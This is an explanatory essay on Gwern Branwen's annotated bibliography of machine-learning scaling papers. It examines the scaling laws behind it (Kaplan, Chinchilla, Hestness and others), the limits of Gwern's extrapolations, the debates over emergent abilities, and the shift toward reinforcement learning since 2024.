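# Gwern's annotated bibliography of machine learning scaling and the "blessings of scale"

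## What is Gwern's scaling bibliography, and why was it made?

*Machine Learning Scaling* is an annotated list of research papers about what happens to neural networks as they get bigger. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen compiled it for his website, gwern.net, and announced it in October 2021. Under the title, he describes the selection as papers "showing smooth scaling of neural net performance" as the networks get more parameters, data and compute. The page has about 160 links, most of them to papers.

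The bibliography accompanies Gwern's May 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* and provides much of the evidence for its argument. In the essay, he gave the name "blessings of scale" to the observation that larger networks trained on more data become more stable, more general and more capable without any new design.

### The terms

A neural network turns an input, such as half a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by multiplying and adding numbers. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters, and their count is the usual measure of its size. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters. To train a network, researchers run it on batches of examples and adjust the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce its errors. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, so it grows with both the network's size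 and the amount of data.

Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. For text, researchers give it in bits or nats per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. A loss of 2 bits per token is equivalent, on average, to choosing among four equally likely tokens. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict large amounts of raw data, such as internet text, before they train it for any particular task.

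In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by a fifth. A network with 1 million parameters and a loss of 5 bits would drop to 4 bits at 10 million parameters, 3.2 at 100 million and 2.56 at 1 billion. The absolute gain shrinks from 1 bit to 0.8 to 0.64, and each step needs ten times the parameters of the one before. Halving the loss takes about 1,300 times as many parameters. On a graph with two logarithmic axes the points fall on a straight line, so a laboratory can train a few small, cheap networks, extend the line and estimate how well an expensive one will do.

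A scaling law is a formula of this kind that researchers have fitted to real training runs. Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, credits Rosenfeld and colleagues with a form that covers network size and data together:

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grows, so adding parameters without adding data eventually stops helping. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The Rosenfeld paper is on Gwern's list.

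### From sceptic to list-maker

Gwern was sceptical of scaling at first. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, an August 2024 conversation with the podcaster, he says he first came across the idea in the mid-2000s, when he was reading the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He understood them to mean that AI would remain more or less futile until computers matched the brain's computing power, and that the right network design would then turn up. He found this ludicrous. He thought algorithms were difficult mathematics, and that nobody could find the right one just by buying a bigger computer.

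He followed the argument anyway, mostly through the blog of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Legg extended Moravec's and Kurzweil's trend lines with newer figures and predicted a first generalist system around 2019, roughly human-like agents around 2025, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030.

Gwern spent the following years reading papers. DanNet and AlexNet, two networks that did unusually well at recognising images in the early 2010s, made him wonder whether they were isolated successes or what Legg had predicted. He noticed that datasets and models kept growing, and that researchers who had trained on one graphics processor were now using two, and later eight. Every few days somebody applied the same kind of network to another problem. He remembers changing his mind through a "gradual trickle of drops" rather than at a single moment, as the evidence came to fit Moravec's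 view of the world better than his own.

GPT-2 shook Gwern in 2019. He treated GPT-3 as the crucial test because OpenAI had taken an existing approach and made the model 117 times larger. If scaling was bogus, the result should have been unimpressive. A chart of GPT-3's few-shot learning, its ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples in its prompt, settled the question for him.

Gwern told this story four years after the event, so it may have become tidier in the retelling, but *The Scaling Hypothesis* supports the important part. In that essay he admits that GPT-3 surprised him. Based on several earlier large models, he had thought the scaling curves were starting to bend and that by 100 billion parameters further scaling might be hard to justify. He was therefore a fairly recent convert when he wrote the essay, and it has some of a convert's impatience.

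After reading the GPT-3 paper, Gwern looked at Twitter and saw people concluding that scaling worked badly because the model had not even set new records. "That made me so angry I had to write all this up," he told Patel. He thought the critics overrated clever algorithms, as he once had, and had missed the earlier evidence, which may be why he made a list of overlooked papers. His main example is *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a 2017 paper from the Chinese company Baidu. He believes it should have been the most important paper of its year, but most people forgot it. It is the third entry in the bibliography.

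Before making the bibliography, Gwern set up a Reddit forum, r/mlscaling. He announced it on 30 October 2020, according to the *Scaling Laws* page on LessWrong, a discussion site with a strong interest in AI where he often posts. His description of the forum, *ML Scaling Subreddit*, compares its subject to high-energy physics: most research is small, but some of it needs special methods, big investments and consortia. He wanted members to discuss questions such as why such large models work, who would pay for them and what the global consequences would be.

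Gwern was already writing the sort of notes that later filled the bibliography when he opened the forum in October 2020. In that month's newsletter, *October 2020 News* (2020), he linked to *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, by Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI, and summed it up as showing that GPT-3 "was not a fluke nor language-specific", because models of images, video and mathematics improved with size in the same way.

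The bibliography followed on 23 October 2021. In *My ML Scaling bibliography*, posted on LessWrong, Gwern (2021) explained that people were again discussing Thompson and colleagues' work on the rising computing requirements of deep learning, and that many of them did not know "what real scaling law research looks like". He recommended the subreddit, but it kept growing, and he thought some readers would prefer something "slightly more organized and compact" than either the subreddit or the essay.

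The page may be about six months older than the announcement. In the index of links on his website, which runs from newest to oldest, the bibliography appears among papers from April 2021.

### What is on the page

The page is a list with almost no connecting text. It begins with general papers, many of them about image recognition, followed by a block labeled "Key GPT papers", which contains OpenAI's scaling-law papers, GPT-3 and their offshoots in translation, programming and fine-tuning. The order is looser after that, with entries on image generation, speech recognition, vision, face recognition, recommendation systems (software that chooses which products or videos to show a user) and even predicting the forces between atoms. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, has its own section, as do theory and history.

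The range of papers is part of the bibliography's argument. Smooth improvement with scale also appears in speech models, board games and shopping recommendations, which is evidence against its being a quirk of language models.

The historical section also suggests that GPT-3 was a late example of an old pattern. Its oldest entry is a 1987 paper by the psychologist Roger Shepard on how people and animals generalise from one stimulus to another. It also lists Banko and Brill's 2001 work on choosing the right word from context using very large collections of text, and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* from 2009. In the essay, Gwern uses Banko and Brill as an early case of what he calls curves that "cross", where one method does worse than another on small data but overtakes it once there is enough.

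Most entries have no comment. Gwern's comments are usually a few words in brackets. Some only state the finding, such as that convolutional networks, the standard design for images, "scale to billions of hashtagged Instagram images". A few are more quantitative. For a 2021 paper by Andy Jones on the board game Hex, he notes smooth scaling over six orders of magnitude of compute, with "2× FLOPS = 66% victory", meaning that a player with twice the computing power wins about two games in three. He adds that ten times more training can replace about fifteen times more search during play. Other comments are closer to reactions. He calls a Chinese replication of two OpenAI image models "shockingly fast", and beside a theory paper he asks whether researchers should expect sudden jumps in ability as networks grow.

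The first entry on the page is the only one labeled a negative result. In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban and colleagues (2016) reported that simpler networks could not match deep convolutional ones, which is a problem for anyone who thinks design matters little at scale. Gwern's note reads "negative result, particularly on scaling—wrong, but why?" It is honest of him to keep the paper and admit he cannot explain it, but he has also decided in advance that it is wrong. His grounds are presumably the several later papers he lists further down, in which very simple networks do well.

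The bracketed remarks are short versions of Gwern's annotations. On gwern.net, many links also open a pop-up with a longer summary, sometimes with figures. When a reader of the bibliography asked for graphs showing abrupt jumps in ability, Gwern replied that the papers usually contain some and that he tries to include them in his annotations, because he considers the jumps a key fact about the blessings of scale. The bibliography's subtitle mentions only smooth scaling, but the jumps are compatible with it, since a model's average loss can fall steadily while a particular skill appears all at once.

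### The page today

Gwern maintained the list for a while, though inconsistently. When a commenter asked in 2021 why DeepMind's work on generally capable game-playing agents was missing, he answered "Backlogged", and the paper is now on the page. In the same thread he offered a new historical example, the story of a dataset that Bill Highleyman collected around 1961, but he never added it to the historical section. As of mid-2026, the only entry from after 2022 is a 2024 paper on fine-tuning language models.

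Gwern continued collecting in the *'AI scaling' directory*, his index of everything on his site with that tag. It has several hundred entries and runs to June 2026. The bibliography has become something like an introduction to the directory, which includes it as an entry. The bibliography links to the directory in turn, and the website stores its text in the directory's folder under the name "abstract".

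They are different kinds of collection, however. The directory includes anything Gwern finds relevant, such as news reports about staff leaving Elon Musk's company xAI, blog posts, interviews and a 1940 magazine article about nuclear chain reactions. It also includes skeptics such as the psychologist Gary Marcus and Patel himself, who has doubts about how soon AGI will come. Much of it seems to come from routine filing. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a May 2022 follow-up to the essay, Gwern mentions that he has spent days tagging old notes, and that papers from 2015 now seem to him to be from the Stone Age.

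The most important paper missing from the bibliography is *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in March 2022 and commonly called "Chinchilla" after its model. It found that following the best-known scaling law on the list, from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, led to a poor division of compute between a bigger network and more data. A newcomer who learns the subject from Gwern's page alone will therefore learn an outdated way to divide compute.

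Gwern had stopped maintaining the list carefully, though he still added a few other papers from that year. He wasn't suppressing this paper, since it is in the directory and he relied on it in his May 2022 follow-up to predict that parameter counts would stop climbing.

Villalobos's review for Epoch AI, written fifteen months later, covers much of the same ground, and 18 of its 28 references are also on Gwern's page. But Villalobos tabulates the fitted formulas, which Gwern does not, and explains how he chose his papers. He includes papers from 2015 onward that report a measured scaling law, propose a better formula or fitting method, offer a theory of why scaling behaves as it does, or connect scaling with lower-level properties of models.

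None of those criteria requires the result to be favourable. Villalobos identifies four findings from 2022, including Chinchilla, which suggest that scaling laws are less universal than people had thought. Only one of the four, *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* by Caballero and colleagues, is in the bibliography. The gap is partly due to dates and partly due to Gwern's subtitle, which describes a list of papers that show smooth scaling. Readers can't learn from such a list how often researchers looked for smooth scaling and found something else.

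## What do the listed papers measure, and how far can their curves be trusted?

*Machine Learning Scaling* gives few numbers, so its case depends on what the linked papers measured. Five of them, published between 2001 and 2021, cover growth in data, network size, compute and task difficulty.

The oldest listed paper, Banko and Brill's *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), came out of an attempt to build a better grammar checker. The task was to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than", using the words around them. Edited text already contains the right word, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. Before refining any algorithm, Banko and Brill trained four simple existing ones on more text, up to 1 billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used on the problem. Average accuracy over ten sets of confusable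 words rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase and hadn't levelled off at 1 billion. This trend isn't a power law, and it must eventually flatten because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

They also had the algorithms label new text themselves. The added text helped only while the labels were good enough. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% at 100 million words but fell to 95.9% at 500 million, while training on 1 billion correctly labeled words gave 98.8%.

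Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained deep networks for translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition on a series of samples, each about twice the size of the one before. They searched for the best network at each size, using about 50 years of processor time in total. Error fell as a power law of the amount of data in all four fields. Theorists had expected exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured ones were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, so error fell much more slowly than expected. Better network designs reduced the error at each data size but did not increase the exponent.

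One detail affects how far I would trust those lines, if a reader wants a reason for caution: when the language models drifted off the power law at larger data sizes, Hestness and colleagues

 took the drift as a sign of poor settings and tuned further. The tuned models landed on the line or just above it. That is sensible engineering, and Hestness and colleagues report it openly, but it means that points off the line got more attention than points on it.

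Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, varied network size and compute as well as data. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss followed a power law in each of the three quantities as long as the other two weren't bottlenecks. The network's shape mattered little, since changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

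Later that year Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, extended the method to images, video, paired images and text, and mathematics problems. They included a floor for the loss, like the E in Rosenfeld's formula, and found that the loss above it followed a power law. They reported no floor for language because they couldn't make a meaningful estimate of it, even from the largest models' results.

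The table converts some of the fitted exponents into the effect of a tenfold increase.

| Source | Task | What grows | Exponent | Fall per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Predicting words | Data | 0.066 | 14% |
| Hestness and colleagues | Translation | Data | 0.128 | 26% |
| Hestness and colleagues | Speech recognition | Data | 0.299 | 50% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Predicting text | Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
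| Kaplan and colleagues | Predicting text | Data | 0.095 | 20% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Predicting text | Compute | 0.050 | 11% |
| Henighan and colleagues | Images, 32×32 pixels | Compute | 0.10 | 21% of the part above the floor |
| Henighan and colleagues | Mathematics problems | Compute | 0.17 | 32% of the part above the floor |

Language has some of the shallowest slopes in the table, although it is the field where scaling became famous.

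The board game Hex allowed a cleaner test, because a researcher can make the problem harder by enlarging the board. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 points of Elo, the rating system used in chess. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Curves fitted to the small boards predicted the curves for larger ones, and the predictions improved as Jones added boards to the fit. All the training took about 500 hours of graphics-card time.

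AlphaZero also searches through possible moves during a game, so it can use extra compute there instead of in training. At the rate Gwern quotes in his note, a network that examines 150 positions per move could examine only 10 after ten times the training and play equally well. The curve is smooth in the middle but flat at both ends, because very weak networks play at random and the best already play perfectly, so more compute can't improve them.

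### Gwern's extrapolation

GPT-3 was a real test of the language curve because it was over a hundred times larger than any model Kaplan and colleagues had used. Their formula gives a loss of about 1.76 at GPT-3's compute, compared with 1.73 from the formula fitted to the GPT-3 models.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern extended that second formula:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 of them, so 2.57 × C^(−0.048) is 2.57 × 0.675, or 1.73. With 1,000 times the compute, it is 2.57 × 0.484, or 1.24.

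Gwern then guessed that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a human, which puts human-level loss at roughly 0.86. By the formula, reaching that loss would take about 8 billion petaflop/s-days, or 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. He estimated that this would cost around $10 trillion in 2020, falling to about $1 billion by 2038 if the price of a given level of performance kept halving every 16 months. He himself called the extrapolation irresponsible.

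Gwern compares losses in different units. His figure of 3.3 for GPT-2 is the base-2 logarithm of 10, so it is in bits, but his 1.73 for GPT-3 is in nats. It comes from the formula 2.57 · C^(−0.048), which Henighan and colleagues write as (C / 3.47×10⁸)^(−0.048) and label as nats per token. The two forms are equivalent because 3.47×10⁸ raised to the power 0.048 is 2.57. GPT-2's loss in nats is 2.3, so the drop to 1.73 was about a quarter, not the half that Gwern describes.

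The correction helps his argument. He asked what another 30% drop might bring if a 50% drop had produced GPT-3's new abilities. If a 25% drop was enough to produce them, the projected 28% drop from another thousandfold increase looks more impressive.

Gwern's estimate of the compute needed to reach human level rests on a very weak human benchmark. He relied partly on a human score from an OpenAI blog post that gave no source. The estimate is also extremely sensitive to the figure chosen for human level. If that figure is 1.0 instead of 0.86, the required compute drops from 2.2 million times GPT-3's to about 95,000 times.

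The essay gives a second human benchmark, 0.7 bits per character, which doesn't fit the first. The dataset Kaplan and colleagues used has about 4.2 characters per token. At that ratio, GPT-3's 1.73 nats per token is about 0.6 bits per character, so by this benchmark GPT-3 would already have predicted text better than people. The comparison is rough because the test texts differ, but it makes 0.86 hard to defend as the human level.

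### Chinchilla and the floor

The 2022 Chinchilla paper, by Hoffmann and colleagues, changed the advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model about 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute.

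Villalobos attributes the change to better training settings and tests at larger scales. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of it to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. They left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model but very little of a big one. They did so because it produced "significantly cleaner scaling laws", but it also contributed to the wrong advice.

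Hoffmann and colleagues also used Rosenfeld's formula and estimated its floor, E, at 1.69 nats per token. Their formula gives a loss of about 2.0 for a model with GPT-3's parameters and data, so even infinite parameters and data could lower it by only about 15%. Gwern's formula has no floor and gives a 28% reduction for a thousandfold increase in compute. His figures of 1.24 and 0.86 are both below the 1.69 floor, but the two teams used different text and tokens, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

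Over a limited range, a curve with a floor can look almost exactly like one without. The difference becomes large only further out, where Gwern was extrapolating. For 32×32 images, for example, the formula from Henighan and colleagues gives a loss of 2.35 at 1 petaflop/s-day and 2.28 at 1,000. The part of the loss above the floor halves, but the total falls by just 3%.

Kaplan and colleagues recognized that their curves couldn't continue forever. Their compute law predicted an 11% lower loss for each tenfold increase in compute, but the data they would add with it allowed a fall of only about 6%. They calculated that the two laws would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. That is about three times GPT-3's compute, while Gwern's projection extended to a thousand times GPT-3's.

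The floor is uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from one of Hoffmann's published charts and fitted the formula again. They got a floor of about 1.82 and found that the original formula fitted the points poorly. The original error margins were also implausibly narrow. Margins that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. The new fit still supported the practical advice to grow parameters and data together.

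Further scaling can still be useful when a loss curve has a floor. Henighan and colleagues interpret the floor as the randomness in the data, which no model could predict, and the loss above it as what the model has yet to learn. On that reading, a small percentage fall in total loss can be a large part of the loss above the floor.

### Running out of text

Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter made data a much bigger constraint. At that ratio, a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need roughly 32 trillion tokens, and Gwern's human-level model would need about 1,500 trillion. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the total stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens.

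*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) reports that training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on new data, but that the benefit of repetition fades after that.

Kim and colleagues, in *Pre-Training under Infinite Compute* (2025), fixed the data at 200 million tokens and assumed unlimited compute. The usual approach of training larger models with more passes over the data eventually made the loss worse, because the models memorised their training text. Much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, solved this, and the best setting was about 30 times the normal one. Loss then fell smoothly towards a floor as model size increased, and combining several independently trained models lowered the floor. They estimated that these methods together could match the standard approach with about a fifth of the data.

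This is encouraging for scaling, but 200 million tokens is about 1/1,500 of what GPT-3 was trained on, and the claim that the savings persist with more data is extrapolated from fitted curves. Researchers are still working on the problem, and Gwern's *‘AI scaling’ directory* includes a 2026 paper on it, *Q0: Primitives for Hyper-Epoch Pretraining*, by Mandal and colleagues.

### The dispute with Thompson

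In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson and colleagues collected results from more than 1,000 papers in fields such as image recognition and translation, and estimated how performance had risen with computing power. In image recognition, halving the error seemed to take about 500 times the compute. They projected that cutting the error on ImageNet, a standard image test, from 11.5% to 5% would cost on the order of $100 billion, and concluded that progress along these lines was becoming unsustainable.

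Gwern calls the paper an example of "how not to do scaling papers". In a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he objects that its curves come from scattered figures in very different papers instead of controlled experiments, predict almost nothing, and probably overestimate the costs. He also complains that it ignores existing scaling research.

Published systems differ in their data, design and tuning as well as their compute, so a curve drawn through them can't isolate the effect of compute. Controlled experiments can also mislead. Kaplan's curves fit the measurements very closely but still gave the wrong balance between parameters and training data.

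The economic point is better supported than the curves. By the formula Gwern used, halving a language model's loss takes about 1.9 million times as much compute, far more than Thompson's figure of 500 times for halving image error. Because the measures differ, this doesn't show that Thompson's estimate was too low, but it does show that returns still diminish in controlled experiments. Gwern mainly disagrees about whether that matters. He thought that small falls in loss could bring large gains in ability, that a few million dollars for GPT-3 was trivial next to the billions spent on particle accelerators, and that costs would keep falling. Thompson and colleagues also thought that continued progress would need more efficient methods, so the two sides are closer than Gwern's footnote suggests.

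### What a list of smooth curves can prove

The bibliography is good evidence that smooth scaling can happen in many fields, but its results were filtered by researchers as well as by Gwern's preference for smooth curves. Researchers who get an uneven curve may keep tuning, change what they measure, or never publish. These choices can be reasonable, but they make the published curves look smoother than the typical first attempt.

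Successful forecasts are harder to dismiss. Kaplan's formula gave a close prediction of GPT-3's loss before anyone had trained a language model that large, and Jones's results on small boards predicted those on larger ones. But forecasts can fail, and Villalobos cites a finding by Caballero and colleagues that it is hard to predict from smaller experiments where a curve will break.

Villalobos didn't select for smooth curves but still found that loss scales predictably across a wide range of tasks and model designs when researchers train and test a model on the same task. The pattern was much less reliable when they moved a model to a substantially different task, and loss on the original task was a poor guide to performance on the new one.

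## Does scale bring the "blessings" Gwern claimed for it?

Falling loss matters only if it brings abilities that people want, and the loss curves alone can't show that it does. Gwern argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that lower loss does bring such abilities.

### The argument

Gwern's first example of a blessing is that large networks become stable to train. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, learned steadily from batches of millions of examples. Large networks then generalise. In CoinRun, a game with an unlimited supply of levels, an agent trained on hundreds of levels masters those and gets worse at others, but an agent trained on thousands begins to cope with levels it has never seen. Finally, large networks show meta-learning, or learning how to learn. OpenAI trained a robot hand, Dactyl, in millions of randomly varied simulations, and its network came to use its first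 movements to work out how the hand behaved, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

To explain this, Gwern suggests that a large network contains a huge number of sub-models, each a different way of fitting the data. Many fit it badly, but their errors average out, which biases the network towards simple solutions. The sub-models that memorise examples or rely on superficial clues are the quickest to learn, so a network with too little data or training ends up with those.

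Arithmetic is his main example. A short table of memorised sums can take less room than a general procedure for addition. But while there are only 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers, there are 8.1 billion ways to add two five-digit ones. As the number of examples grows, the table gets too large, and eventually the simplest sub-model that predicts them all is one that does addition. Gwern thinks meta-learning appears in the same way, once the text contains so many slightly different tasks that a general method for learning tasks is simpler than learning each one separately.

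GPT-3's arithmetic gave little support for this. In OpenAI's tests it correctly added two-digit numbers 100% of the time, three-digit numbers 80% of the time and five-digit numbers 9% of the time, as if it had memorized some sums rather than learned to add. Gwern blamed much of the failure on the way the model splits numbers into tokens, since adding commas to the numbers improved its results.

Small networks provide better evidence. In 2021 Power and colleagues at OpenAI described "grokking", in which a network memorises its arithmetic examples, fails on new ones for a long time and then, after much more training, gets those right too. So small networks, at least, can switch from memorising to calculating.

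### The last fractions of a bit

Gwern then explains why predicting text should require understanding. He describes a network's progress in bits per character, using figures he says are only illustrative. Random guessing scores 8 bits. Knowing which letters are common lowers that to about 5, and knowing words lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the network's sentences begin to make sense. After that, each improvement is numerically tiny but requires much more of the model.

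In Gwern's example sentence, "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream," a model that guessed at random between "he" and "she" would waste one bit. Averaged over the sentence's 73 or so characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character, which is why he puts the benefit of understanding pronouns at under 0.02. Remembering ten sentences later that a character has died is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

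Gwern thought models' prediction loss was still more than 0.4 bits per character above his human benchmark of 0.7. He argued that this gap reflected everything they lacked, including logic, causality and a sense of what other people are thinking. He asked how anyone could say that a model didn't understand if it closed the gap.

But a model can also lower its average loss by knowing far more names, dates and stock phrases than any person does, and this seems to be what happened. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, writes that even tiny models like GPT-2 appear to be superhuman at predicting the next token, although they do much worse than people on most other things. He concedes that "something is clearly missing" from his earlier story, and suspects that people are better at predicting the tokens that matter. The 0.7 figure therefore no longer works as a target. The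 pronoun calculation still holds, but it also implies that the loss can't show whether a model has important knowledge, because such knowledge makes so little difference to it.

Gwern had doubts in 2020 as well. The argument had always felt to him like a magic trick, because plenty of algorithms could solve everything in theory but need impossibly large computers. He could also imagine that training would require more text than exists, or that networks would keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him otherwise, so his case depended heavily on one step, from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

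He then described what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, once researchers have a design that scales, such as the Transformer (the type of network behind GPT-3), they can simply train larger versions on more varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well at everything. He ascribed to DeepMind a weak version, in which compute is essential but people still have to invent the right algorithm for each part of the system, much like rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module. He guessed that this would take another decade or two.

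### From lower loss to new abilities

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) accepted most of this, agreeing that loss would keep falling, possibly all the way to the true randomness of text, and that a perfect predictor of text would have most human abilities. But nostalgebraist disagreed about the speed of progress, arguing that a noticeably smarter model might need one tenfold increase in compute or a hundred successive ones.

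Gwern's evidence on speed was that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2, but nost doubted that anyone had measured this properly. A prompt tests both whether the model can do a task and whether it can identify which task the writer has in mind. On most of OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller that had received extra training on each task. Another pseudonymous writer, janus, found that when GPT-3 failed to translate French, its output was often not an attempt at translation. The examples in the prompt mostly helped by making the request clear.

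nost predicted that larger models would mainly "de-noise" abilities that small ones already had, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. The blogger no longer endorsed every claim by the time the draft appeared, and the forecast about reasoning was badly wrong, since language models now prove theorems that mathematicians had left open. The complaint about measurement was a good one, though, and it anticipated a long argument.

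That argument began in the comments, where janus pointed out that many useful tasks need a long run of correct steps. If a task has 100 steps, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time will succeed about three times in 100,000 attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Gradual improvement in single steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

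*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected dozens of such jumps. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. In the GPT-3 family, for instance, performance on a set of arithmetic problems stayed near zero until the models reached 13 billion parameters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring produced many of the jumps. On BIG-Bench, a large test collection, more than 92% of the apparent cases came from two all-or-nothing metrics. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its curve became smooth. Two years earlier, nost had told a commenter that an apparent switch-flip is "almost always an artifact of the map".

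I don't think this refutes emergence, because all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate. For example, a single error can stop a program from running or invalidate a proof. Partial credit reveals progress that all-or-nothing scoring misses, which helps a forecaster who already knows which skill to watch. Gwern's essay gives no method for choosing that skill, and he admitted that, as far as he knew, nobody had predicted in numbers what GPT-3 would be able to do.

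Later work supports janus's reasoning but complicates the arithmetic. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models all the knowledge and planning they needed for a long task, leaving only the execution. Larger models completed many more steps, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single step. But accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in their context. Letting the models reason before answering fixed this, but increasing their size alone did not.

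### The 2022 predictions

In May 2022, Gwern made technical forecasts for the next two years in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, and he has since added notes on many of them. These forecasts are a harder test of his claims than GPT-3, which he explained after the fact, but he is judging their accuracy himself.

Two of Gwern's forecasts were of new blessings of scale. One was robustness to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Bubeck and Sellke had proved in 2021 that a network needs many more parameters to fit data smoothly than to fit it at all, and Gwern expected the largest vision models to become robust without any special defence. He later wrote that this is "not yet proven" and that researchers abandoned the question, partly because the field turned to small models.

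He also expected models that train on a constant stream of new data to develop continual learning, the ability to keep learning without losing old skills. In his note, he writes that scaling research still strongly supports this but that nobody uses it in practice. That assessment seems generous, because a model that could safely keep learning would be very valuable, and developers would have good reason to use the ability if it emerged from scale alone.

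He did better on tables of data, such as medical records or sales figures, where neural networks had not yet replaced older methods based on decision trees. He judges his forecast that they would do so "largely true", but acknowledges that decision-tree specialists disagree. On small tables, he has independent support from Hollmann and colleagues, who reported in *Nature* in 2025 that their pretrained network, TabPFN, beat the previous methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows.

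Gwern was also watching for multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks, to replace attention, the Transformer's method of relating each token to the others. He still calls this plausible, but notes that perceptrons have remained "distinctly inferior". This counts against the strong hypothesis, because it means network design has continued to matter at scale.

Gwern's forecast that parameter counts would stop climbing was more specific. After the Chinchilla result, he expected Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, to remain the largest dense Transformer, which uses every parameter for every token. This held up well among models whose size is public. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters. But total counts kept rising in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from 2025,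 has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token.

Gwern predicted "no major progress" in self-driving cars. He was wrong, and he left no note on the prediction. By August 2024 Waymo was giving more than 100,000 paid rides a week. He also suggested that mathematics would "perhaps" be a surprise. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

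### Where the progress since 2024 came from

The 2020 essay was mostly about pretraining. Gwern used AI researcher Yann LeCun's analogy, in which learning from raw data is the cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of training. Developers now use it to train models to write out long chains of reasoning, and they devote more compute to each answer.

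DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published an unusually clean test in its 2025 report on its R1 model. It took a finished pretrained model and applied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 86.7%. The pretrained model was the same throughout, so none of this gain came from larger pretraining. The starting model still mattered. A smaller one, with 32 billion parameters, reached only 47% after large-scale reinforcement learning.

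Reinforcement learning may also be bringing out abilities that models already gained in pretraining. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning helped models succeed at the first attempt, but that the original models solved as many problems or more when given enough attempts. This looks a lot like the de-noising that nost described, but it proved far more valuable than nost expected. The experiments used fairly small open models, so they don't rule out that longer training adds something new.

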